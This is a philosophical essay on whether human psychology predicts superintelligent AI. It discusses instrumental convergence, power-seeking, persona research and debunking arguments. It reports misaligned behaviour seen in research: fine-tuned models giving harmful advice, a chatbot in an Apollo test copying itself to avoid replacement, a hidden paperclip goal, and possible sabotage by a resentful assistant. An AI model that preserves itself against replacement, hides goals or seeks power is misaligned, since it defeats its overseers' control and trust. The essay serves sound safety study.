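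Both camps can therefore dismiss much of how films portray AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the vengeful or disgusted AI, and Pinker sees no reason why an AI would want to depose its masters. An AI would be moved by revenge, resentment or contempt only if a designer put those motives in or training produced them. The pi agent has no use for them, except perhaps as a threat. Hanson is a partial exception, because he expects developers to make AIs that think roughly as humans do, and warns against enslaving any that "could plausibly resent this".

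### Whether means and ends are folk psychology too

Critics can reply that an observer who predicts that the pi agent will look for computers is using folk psychology, just as he does when he predicts that Steve will go to the shop for a banana. Leaving out pride and hatred makes the reasoning more abstract, but people still developed it for dealing with one another. Dennett would call this innocent anthropomorphizing, but it is innocent only if the machine does behave like something that pursues goals, and people finding that description natural is no evidence that it does.

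Human habits can also shape how people imagine the agent would pursue its goals. Zador argued against Russell that killing people invites retaliation, and that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have countless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. In his view, people think of killing first because humans so often resort to it. Zador is right that Russell's argument does not single out violence. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent, even if it comes about peacefully.

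Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) includes a more basic objection from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the world's resources, and in her view, expecting an intelligent machine to do so rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. This objection is a problem for anyone who calls the fear a projection, because people can hardly project behaviour that they do not show. The person fetching coffee may also behave this way simply because they want many things besides coffee. The same essay quotes the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who thinks that survival cannot be a mere subgoal. In his view, a system cares about existing only if it has something like a living body, which falls apart unless the system keeps maintaining it. That may be true of caring,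 but a chess program protects its king without caring about anything.

Decision theory could provide support that does not rely on intuition. Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility, which assign each possible outcome a number and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. If such an agent can achieve from position B everything it could achieve from position A, then B is at least as good for it, whatever it wants. Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing the numbers at random, with no outcome favoured. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one path leads only to the first while another leaves a choice between the second and third. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so two in three such agents take the path that keeps more options open. If there are 100 outcomes and 99 of them are on one path, 99 in 100 agents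 take that path.

This calculation uses no facts about human minds, but it has limits. Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts the usual argument that any well-optimised agent must satisfy it. He also proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they offer. If one option offers money and another offers knowledge, the choice may depend on what the agent wants. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer when they can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Developers also do not draw goals at random, so the fractions are not a forecast, just as the size of mind space was not.

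Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone predicting a catastrophe therefore has to show that the agent's other concerns will be too weak to prevent it. The pi agent has no other concerns because it was described without any. Carlsmith adds in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic versions of the argument assume an AI could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, the agent has to weigh a much more complicated set of risks.

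Whether AI systems will pursue goals depends partly on what people choose to build. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists the reasons usually given for expecting that they will, the first being that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. That reason is about customers, and folk psychology describes customers fairly well.

Observed systems also provide some evidence, though people easily read too much into it. In 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server on learning that it would be replaced, and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine matches the story to transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research, although Hinton said he had relied on a document from the AI company Anthropic. In the transcripts, researchers had told the chatbot to promote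 renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. It then learned from an email that its replacement would not share this goal, and how it could copy itself. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of a survival instinct and better evidence for instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system with no such instinct will preserve itself when an assigned goal requires it. But by saying that nothing else mattered, the researchers had told the chatbot to ignore the concerns that Thorstad expects to hold an agent back.

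## The case that human psychology is a fair guide to these systems

Yudkowsky's argument implies that imagining oneself in a machine's place is uninformative unless something has made the machine's mind resemble a human one. Developers train today's AI assistants on an enormous amount of human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this has made assistants human-like enough for people to predict them partly the way they predict one another. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude.

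### From predicting text to playing a character

An assistant like Claude begins as a neural network that can only continue text. During pre-training, the first stage, developers give the network the beginnings of a vast number of documents and adjust it until it predicts the rest well. To do this, it has to learn whatever the text depends on. It can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some method of multiplying, or a story without some model of the people in it. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has wanted it for years. The network continues the story by having David protect his own ambitions and write her a lukewarm reference.

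Researchers call the characters a network can produce in this way "personas". They include real people, invented people and science-fiction robots. In the second stage, post-training, developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they like. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly selects and refines one of the personas the network can already produce. They therefore distinguish the network from the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but that people can attribute them to the Assistant just as they can to David.

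The question to ask is what sort of character would give a certain reply, not what we would do in the Assistant's place, because training on that reply should make the Assistant more like that character. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

### Bad code and bad characters

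The main evidence is an effect called emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

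Both results make sense if training selects characters. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, while someone who writes a faulty program for a class is not.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect at OpenAI when they trained models on bad advice in eight subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also tried reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own answers. Rewarding wrong answers again made the models broadly misaligned, and a "bad boy" persona appeared in some models' written reasoning. A score carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and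 colleagues suspect that the bad character was already in the network and easy to bring out.

The researchers looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that bad training had strengthened most, then narrowed these to ten that controlled the misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect responds to passages in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Retraining the insecure-code model on only 120 examples of secure code also removed nearly all the misalignment.

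Later work on smaller models offers similar evidence. In a model that had not been trained on bad data, Nadaf identified the patterns of internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Blocking these patterns during training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random patterns made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it is less surprising that misalignment did not spread more widely. Nadaf also did not reproduce the contrast with the security course. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

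Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such characters come from. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment in four models, and many of the pages they found were about villains, domination and abuse. Training the models on lightly edited versions of these pages did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another AI had written on the same themes led to misalignment in up to about 10% of cases. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than teaching a new one. They did not have the models' real training data, so the link to particular human texts is indirect.

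These experiments make it fairly likely that something like a character links the narrow behaviour to the broad. They are weaker evidence that people can predict such systems, because Wang and colleagues, like others in the field, call the effect surprising, and folk psychology explained it afterwards. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes a less psychological explanation to Soligo and colleagues: the broad solution is easier for the training process to find than the narrow one. Both explanations could be true, since an existing character might make the broad solution easier to find, but the second would not help anyone predict which traits appear together.

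The characters are not always coherent either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved just as harmfully but described themselves as aligned. Human psychology can explain the second group as hypocrites, but because it could explain either result, it did not predict which would occur. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that researchers in this area use vague concepts and too few causal tests, and so read too much into what models do.

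The persona account makes predictions that researchers could test. Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions secret. They could train it to say that it doesn't know the instructions, or that it can't share them. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to give the first answer would make it more likely to lie about other things, because claiming not to know the instructions is what a liar would do.

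### Villains, and stories about machines

If the persona account is right, human psychology is a better guide to today's assistants than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, but that is no reason to expect them to be kind. The characters in human writing include torturers as well as nurses, and the "bad boy" is as human as the helpful assistant. Knowledge of human character can help people work out which traits go together, but they still have to find out which character they are dealing with.

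Some of the available characters are also human ideas about machines. In one test, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a partial sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed it by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal, and think the network took it from what people have written about AI. They also cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to pre-training text made the assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

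This complicates the charge of projection. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nothing about intelligence makes an AI resent unpaid work. But a network trained on human stories may portray an assistant as resentful if it also portrays the assistant as mistreated, and Marks and colleagues worry that such an assistant could sabotage its developer. The belief that AIs resent unpaid work, though false of AIs in general, could therefore become true of AIs trained on the writing of people who held it.

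### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a more general reason to expect minds to agree, however they are trained. It rests on the principle of charity, and a doctoral thesis by Siantonas (2023) traces that principle's development from Wilson through Quine and Davidson to Grandy. An interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language cannot work out what her words mean without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what her words mean. Davidson's solution is to assume that she is largely rational and largely right about the world. If she says the same word whenever a rabbit runs past, it probably means "rabbit". If the interpreter took her to be wrong about nearly everything, he would have no grounds for saying that her beliefs were about rabbits, or that she had beliefs at all. On this view, anything that people can recognise as a mind must agree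 with them about most things.

Human psychology is plausibly a fair guide to a superintelligent agent's beliefs, but this guarantees little. The agent would share many mundane beliefs with people, such as that rabbits are smaller than houses. If it shared 99.9% of a million beliefs, it could still disagree about a thousand, and these might include every belief about what matters.

Davidson extended charity to values. In "Mental Events" (1970), he says an interpreter should try to see the other person as a lover of the good as well as a believer of truths. One reason is that people infer beliefs and desires together. Steve might walk to the shop because he wants bananas and believes the shop has them, but his walk would fit equally well with a horror of bananas and a belief that the shop has none. An interpreter who allowed any desire could therefore make the same behaviour fit almost any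 belief.

So the interpreter needs to assume some limit on the other agent's desires, but not that it shares his final goals. The agent that only wants digits of pi is easy to interpret. It prefers ten computers to one and takes sensible steps to get them, which is enough to identify its goal even though hardly anyone shares it. People interpret cruel human beings in the same way. Under Richard Grandy's stricter version of the principle, the interpreter should attribute to the other agent links between beliefs, desires and surroundings that are as similar as possible to his own. That is good advice for understanding a foreigner, but with a machine it assumes the similarity that has to be established.

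The principle of charity also limits what people can describe as a mind, but it doesn't limit what can harm them. If a system were too strange to interpret, people could no longer describe it as having beliefs and wishes, but it could still take over a hospital's computers.

### Strange abilities

Current assistants make mistakes that few people would. Some have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being good at advanced mathematics. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its private reasoning, then answered that it was incorrect, and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novelist who gets the boiling point of water wrong and so makes a character say something foolish. On this view, the network has failed to portray a competent assistant. That explanation is often reasonable, but very little can count against the theory if human-like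 behaviour is taken as support for it and unhuman behaviour is put down to poor portrayal.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect this unevenness to continue. They call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses fall into the patterns people know, and "strange" if it combines superhuman ability with failures at tasks that seem easy. They think general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and that any way of combining these into a single score is arbitrary. This counts against both Yudkowsky's scale from the amoeba to Einstein and IQ tests for chatbots. A high IQ score may go with other abilities in humans, but it need not do so in AI systems.

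Folk psychology routinely relies on the fact that human abilities tend to go together. Someone who watches an AI assistant miscount the letters in "strawberry" may conclude that it could never outwit him, which would be a fair inference about a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write about abilities, so their argument does not show that an AI's motives would be strange too. But predicting what an agent will do requires knowing what it can do as well as what it wants.

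The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen poses a dilemma about an AI that can do nearly everything people can do. If it shares the underlying mental processes that give people their abilities, people may understand it, but it should be easy to make far more powerful, for example by enlarging its memory or copying one scientist's most productive habits of thought to ten thousand minds. If it does not share those processes, people cannot understand it in the way they understand one another. Two people understand a coffee cup in much the same way because the rest of their thinking is similar. Without that similarity, people can only learn how the AI usually behaves, and such knowledge tends to fail when the AI faces a new kind of situation.

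Benson-Tilsen grants that the two cases are ends of a spectrum and that the reasoning may be wrong. The persona account suggests one way it could be incomplete. A network might portray human motives quite faithfully through processes no human has. Its users would then understand the character well but not the network producing it, and the dilemma's second half would apply to whatever the character does not control.

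### What more training might do

Marks and colleagues leave open how much the character controls. At one extreme, the network has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. They also describe an intermediate case, in which developers reward a network for keeping users talking and it learns to switch personas until one makes the user stay. The system as a whole would then be trying to hold the user's attention even if none of the personas were, and studying the personas would not reveal this.

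One experiment shows how hard it is to tell the Assistant's preferences from those of the network that produces it. Researchers wrote a message from a user who is about to toss a coin. Heads means Claude will solve a probability puzzle, and tails means it will help to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had the network continue the user's words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas over many such cases the network it was built from typically gave the two about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected what the network wrote for the user as well as for the Assistant. The Assistant's character may have leaked into the rest of the text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

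Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples to copy. Networks that started from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues think that training an assistant is different, because the network already has personas that can do what the training rewards, and reusing them is easier than building something new. They expect this to hold less well as post-training grows, or when developers train systems on tasks no human character could perform. They say that post-training grew a great deal in 2025 and that their account did not seem to get worse at predicting assistants' behaviour, but they did not measure this.

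### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives and that this would be fatal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith (2025) finds it plausible that AIs will have alien drives but denies that this would therefore be fatal. He points out that a network learns concepts such as honesty early in its training, so they can shape its motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made our ancestors care about their genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. An AI can still understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith also finds some of the written reasoning of recent models creepy, and suspects that their motives are stranger than they look.

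Carlsmith's main argument is that strangeness matters less for some motives than for others. He considers an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty in every case that came up in training but differs from it in a few other cases. If the AI's task is to remake the world to contain as much schmonesty as possible, the small difference could be disastrous. If schmonesty only leads it to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its operators to gain power, the difference matters only if schmonesty and honesty differ on one of those actions. Carlsmith compares this to recognising a cat in an unusual photograph, which requires a less exact idea of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers recognise cats in such photographs fairly reliably, though they make mistakes no person would make.

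If Carlsmith is right, a safe AI need not be very human, and people can reject human-based intuitions about AI without concluding that it will be dangerous. But his argument also makes those intuitions less useful. An operator who trusts an AI because it seems honest is predicting that it will behave like an honest person in untested situations, where honesty and schmonesty may differ. Carlsmith accepts that alien motives make such predictions less certain. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose dangerous options people can still restrict, and thinks relying on strange drives to restrain a superintelligent agent would be extremely dangerous.

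### How anyone could tell

To show that the likeness lasts, researchers would have to test systems trained with far more reinforcement learning than the briefly fine-tuned models in these experiments. Before each new generation of models, they could write down two sets of forecasts for a range of new situations, one of what a person with the assistant's apparent character would do and one of what a system would do if it simply pursued whatever its training had rewarded. Some situations should have no human precedent, such as running factories in a hundred places from sensor readings, and some should give the system a real chance to gain power. If the first set stayed more accurate than the second as reinforcement learning increased, that would be good evidence for the persona account. The evidence would be better still if strengthening or weakening persona features continued to change what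 the system pursued over long tasks. If the first set got less accurate with each generation, people would have reason to stop relying on such forecasts well before anyone built a superintelligent agent.

Even if human psychology correctly predicted the behavior of many weaker systems, it might still fail for a superintelligent agent. It might fail even if the agent had entirely human motives. No person has ever been so much more capable than everyone else, so nobody knows how a person in that position would behave.

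## When the origin of an intuition undermines it

Some people may expect a superintelligent agent to be kind because they picture it as a person, as Yudkowsky says, and others may expect it to dominate because they picture it as a dominant male, as Pinker says. Whether either explanation should change anyone's mind is a separate question, which philosophers have mostly discussed with other examples. *Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) finds such arguments about morality, religion, colour, mathematics and free will, among other subjects.

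### Horses' gods and a remembered breakfast

The early Greek philosopher Xenophanes observed that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies, voices and clothes, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. Yudkowsky makes much the same complaint about how people imagine machines. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, notes that most people feel the force of Xenophanes' observation, but that the gods might still look human. Inferring from a belief's origin that it is false is called the genetic fallacy, a term that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined in 1934. A belief's origin settles whether it is true only in rare cases, such as when it came from an all-knowing god who never lies.

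Four years later Hans Reichenbach separated the question of how someone arrived at a theory from whether it is justified. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin". He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933. A belief can also be justified even if the person holding it would have believed otherwise with a different upbringing. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, points out that anyone raised by flat-earthers would probably think the earth is flat, but that this gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that it is round.

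But origins sometimes matter. In *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity*, Barker describes two cases. In both, you believe you ate a durian, a tropical fruit, for breakfast because you seem to remember eating it. In the first case, a trusted friend says she watched you eat it. In the second, she says she watched you take a drug that causes memory loss and vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. The memory feels the same in both cases. You can go on believing it if the meal caused it, but you have lost your reason to if the drug did.

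In philosophy, a defeater is information that takes away the justification for a belief. The news about the drug is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for the belief without showing that it is false. If your friend had instead watched you eat nothing but toast, that would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that you did not eat a durian. After an undercutting defeater, you fall back on whatever you would have thought without the memory. If you have durian every morning, you will still think you probably ate one, but if you have never bought one, you will think you didn't. Similarly, someone who stops trusting an intuition about a superintelligent agent falls back on whatever they would have thought without it.

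### Three accounts of debunking

Philosophers disagree about why the drug undermines the belief and the meal does not. One answer is that the drug would have given you the memory even if you had not eaten a durian. On this account, a belief's origin undermines it by showing that it is insensitive, meaning that the person would have held it even if it were false. Egeland attributes the view to Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson, and to Justin Clarke-Doane. The view seems to fit the intuition about kindness well. People who imagined themselves in a superintelligent agent's place would presumably expect it to be kind even if it were going to be indifferent to people.

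A belief can be justified without being sensitive. Egeland quotes an example from the philosopher Roger White, in which a jury has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and matching blood on the murder weapon. The jurors are justified in believing that the defendant is guilty, and therefore in believing that nobody framed him by planting this evidence. But their belief that nobody framed him is insensitive, because if someone had, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and believed the same thing.

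Insensitivity also gives no clear answer about beliefs that could not have been false. Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, describe Fred, who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because someone he took for a mathematician told him it had been proved. He then learns that his informant belonged to a society of Fermat's descendants, who know no mathematics and tell everyone the theorem has a proof. Fred has lost his reason for believing the theorem, but because it is a mathematical truth, it is hard to make sense of what he would have believed if it had been false. Korman and Locke use this case mainly against a related account, which says that a belief's origins undermine it by showing that it could easily have been wrong, but they think similar cases are a problem for sensitivity too.

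Their own account concerns what explains the belief. Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then learns that the author has had no contact with the country, even indirectly, and made it all up. Her belief is undermined because nothing suitably related to Namibia's butterflies explains it. It is hard to say what "suitably related" means. It can't mean that the fact itself must explain the belief, because tomorrow's sunrise does not explain why anyone expects it today. Similarly, no future superintelligent agent has caused anyone's present hopes or fears about it, so that requirement would debunk the optimists' and the pessimists' beliefs alike.

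In Korman and Locke's final version, a person's belief loses its justification if, given everything else she ought to believe, she is not entitled to think that the facts she treats as reasons support it. Past sunrises support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. A book's mention of butterflies would normally support Nysha's belief, but it doesn't once she knows that the author invented them.

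Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, object that a belief can have good support that plays no part in explaining it. In their example, a random cosmic event gives Gabby, as a child, the belief that ripe Gala apples are red, and fixes it so firmly that no experience could strengthen or weaken it. She later sees many ripe Gala apples, all of them red. Then she learns about the event. Because the event explains her belief and had nothing to do with apples, an account based on explanation implies that she has lost her justification. But she has seen the apples, so it would be odd to say she no longer has good reason to think they are red.

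Korman and Locke partly answer this by claiming only that a belief is defeated on its current grounds, and they allow that the person may have better grounds available. Philosophers commonly distinguish having good reason to believe something from believing it for that reason. Gabby has good reason to believe that the apples are red, but she doesn't believe it for that reason, so part of the dispute is about which of the two a debunking argument is supposed to remove. For superintelligence, it is more useful to ask whether people have good reason for their expectations, whatever first caused them.

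Bourget and Mendelovici propose that a ground for a belief is debunked when someone learns that the ground is no more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Alice gave him an A, and then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A whether or not he was a good student, so the grade is no evidence that he is one. The account also applies to Gabby's case. The cosmic event would have given her the belief whatever colour the apples were, so her having the belief is no evidence that it is true. But she would be much less likely to have seen red apples if Gala apples were not red, so what she saw is still evidence.

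When a belief rests on an intuition alone, the person's only ground for it is the fact that they have the intuition. Bourget and Mendelovici suggest that many of the best-known debunking arguments target such beliefs because people who lose that ground have little other support for the belief.

### How much an intuition is worth

Let K again be the statement that a superintelligent agent would be kind, and let Q now be the fact that people have the intuition that it would be. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of K once we take the intuition into account:

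P(K | Q) = P(Q | K) P(K) / [P(Q | K) P(K) + P(Q | not K) P(not K)]

Suppose that, leaving the intuition aside, the agent has a 50% chance of being kind, so that 100 of 200 possible agents are kind. If the intuition arises with probability 0.9 whether or not the agent is kind, people will expect kindness from 90 of the kind agents and 90 of the others. Half of these 180 agents are kind, so the probability stays at 50%. If the intuition arises with probability 0.9 when the agent is kind and 0.6 when it is not, people will expect kindness from 90 kind agents and 60 others. Of these 150 agents, 90 are kind, so the probability rises to 60%.

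| Chance of the intuition if the agent is kind | Chance of the intuition if it is not | Probability of kindness, starting from 50% | Probability of kindness, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 50% |

The intuition's probability is 0.9 in every row when the agent is kind, so its weight as evidence depends on how often it would arise if the agent were not kind. How vivid or common it is makes no difference by itself. The starting point also matters, because a person who began at 10% and then gives the intuition no weight goes back to 10%, not to 50%.

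Debunking is therefore a matter of degree. Suppose someone took her intuition that an agent is kind to be as reliable as the bottom row, and so went from 50% to 90% confident. If she learns that the intuition had a 60% chance of arising even if the agent were not kind, she should drop to 60%, which removes most of her support but not all of it. Bourget and Mendelovici think that justification comes in degrees in this way. An impression can even count against what it suggests. If people get an impression of kindness from 60% of kind agents and 90% of unkind ones, having the impression lowers the probability that an agent is kind from 50% to 40%. This could happen with an impression of a particular system if unkind agents tried harder to seem kind.

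When many people share an intuition because they have the same sort of brain, their agreement adds little evidence that it is correct. Suppose ten people have the intuition that an agent is kind, and each was one and a half times as likely to have it if the agent was kind as if it wasn't. If their intuitions were independent, together they would raise the probability that the agent is kind from 50% to about 98%. If all ten have the intuition because of the brain they share, the probability stays close to the 60% that one person's intuition would support.

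Bourget and Mendelovici interpret these probabilities by setting aside our knowledge that many people have the intuition, which would otherwise seem to make its probability 1 whatever the agent is like. They compare this to a man who knows that he has no lottery tickets. Asked how likely he would be to win if he held half of them, he should say 50%, which he can work out by setting aside the fact that he has none. We can similarly ask how likely the intuition would be to arise in each case. But nobody can collect 200 superintelligent agents and count, so anyone who proposes numbers for the table has to argue for them.

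### A good instrument in a new place

The drug in Barker's example never produces reliable memories of breakfast, but social cognition, the set of abilities people use to understand one another, usually works. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, contrasts vision, which evolved because an accurate picture of food and predators helped our ancestors survive, with the moral sense, which evolved to make them cooperate. Social cognition is probably closer to vision, because a person who badly misread rivals and friends would have done worse than one who understood them.

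An intuition about a superintelligent agent is like a reading from a good instrument in a new place. A bathroom scale that shows 60 kilograms for a man at home will show about 10 for him on the Moon, but it will still be nearly right on a high mountain. Someone who knew everything about the scale's springs couldn't tell which reading to trust without knowing something about gravity in those places.

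Koon tells a story with the same feature. In 2988, human explorers meet aliens who feel obliged to stay out of certain regions of their planet and can't say why, except that the regions are forbidden. The explorers find lead underground there and conjecture that it was once radioactive thorium, which damaged reproductive cells, so that natural selection favoured aliens who felt bound to keep away. Koon thinks that the aliens, on hearing this, are no longer justified in believing that they ought to stay out, and most readers will probably agree. If we think of the feeling as a warning of danger, though, it was once a good one. The explorers know it is out of date because the thorium has turned to lead, which they learned by examining the ground rather than the aliens' minds.

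Some people use evolution to debunk morality, on the grounds that natural selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs are true. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, the philosopher Katia Vavova replies that this is equally so of beliefs about tigers, which are mostly right because true beliefs about tigers help people avoid getting eaten. The debunker therefore needs another premise, that the true moral beliefs differ from the useful ones. Most people accept this premise because they already have views about morality, such as that it does not require them to have as many babies as possible.

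The argument about superintelligence needs a premise of the same kind:

1. People expect a superintelligent agent to be kind because they apply to it the abilities they use to predict one another.
2. These abilities work when the other mind resembles a human one in the respects the prediction depends on.
3. A superintelligent agent would not resemble a human in those respects.
4. So the expectation is no evidence that the agent would be kind.

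Psychologists can investigate where the expectation comes from and how accurate it is about people. They cannot establish that the agent would differ from people, because that depends on how developers make it and what their methods produce. Yudkowsky and the proponents of the persona account could agree on every fact about human psychology and still disagree about whether the argument succeeds. Similarly, someone who wants to debunk the fear of domination has to hold both that the fear comes from experience of ambitious men and that the agent would lack their ambition and have no other reason to seek power.

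A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that when people expect another person to be kind, they are right 80% of the time. Let r be the probability that the agent resembles people in the respects that matter, and b the probability that it would be kind if it did not. Then the probability that an agent people expect to be kind really is kind is

0.8r + b(1 − r)

If r is 90% and b is 10%, the result is 73%. If r is 10% and b is still 10%, the result falls to 17%. If r is 10% but b is 50%, because developers have found some other way to make machines kind, the result is 53%. Better psychology would improve the 80% estimate, but the result depends mostly on r and b, which are both about AI.

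Vavova concludes from the moral case that nobody can learn that they are likely to be mistaken about a subject without assuming something about it. Koon (2024) disagrees in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*. If you found out that a roulette wheel had chosen one of your beliefs, you should stop trusting that belief, however little you knew about its subject. The intuition about kindness is a little like this, because a person who imagines being a machine uses no information about the machine. But a roulette wheel has no connection with any subject, while social cognition reliably gives human answers, which are right wherever the other mind is human enough. Someone with no views about AI would therefore be right to call the intuition untested and want a reason before relying on it, but they would need some view about AI to call it worthless.

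In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) raises a problem for people who use brain research to discredit some moral intuitions. If they argue that an intuition is unreliable because it is emotional or evolved, their inference is bad. If they argue that it responds to something morally irrelevant, their argument rests on that judgement and does not need the brain research. The projection argument faces a similar problem, but psychology contributes more to it. Unless we know that people picture machines as human, we might take their confidence as a sign that they had noticed something about machines. The psychology explains why they would be just as confident if they had noticed nothing.

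People can also dispute whether an intuition came from projection. In Srinivasan's example, a critic says her feminist beliefs come from left-wing indoctrination, and she answers that they come from reflecting on women's experiences. She argues that there is no neutral way to decide which description of her method is right, because each side relies on its view of whether the beliefs are true. Someone who expects a superintelligent agent to be kind could likewise say that her expectation comes from careful thought about what great intelligence involves, not from projection.

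An experiment could help test whether the intuition depends on facts about the machine. Researchers could describe different AI systems to different groups and ask each group how kind a far more capable version would be. The descriptions would vary in whether developers trained the system on human writing, what they rewarded and how it behaved in tests. If the answers hardly changed, that would be good evidence that the intuition does not depend on such facts. If they did change, researchers would still have to find out whether people were responding to the right ones.

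### Other support for the same belief

People can have good reason to hold a debunked belief. Bourget and Mendelovici describe Wilma, who has an innate and unshakeable belief that parents must care for their children. She learns in a biology course that natural selection produced this belief without regard to moral truth. But she has also met what she considers a strong philosophical argument for it, so she can reasonably keep it, even though the argument is not what makes her believe it. Similarly, a woman who has feared AI since seeing a film as a child may later come across the argument for instrumental convergence. Tracing her fear to the film does not weaken that argument. If the argument warrants tripling the odds of a danger she would otherwise put at 50%, she should end at 75% whether or not she ever saw the film.

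The other support has to be really independent, however. Some philosophers reply to evolutionary debunking arguments that people can discover moral truths by rational reflection, free from evolution's influence. McKay answers that such reflection depends on an evolved grasp of morality that people already have. An argument that a superintelligent agent would be kind can depend on the original intuition in the same way, as in Yudkowsky's fallacy at one remove. One check is to restate each premise about an agent that nobody would mistake for a person, such as the one that only wants digits of pi. If the premise no longer seems plausible, it probably seemed so before because people were picturing a human, and anyone who relies on it should look for other evidence.

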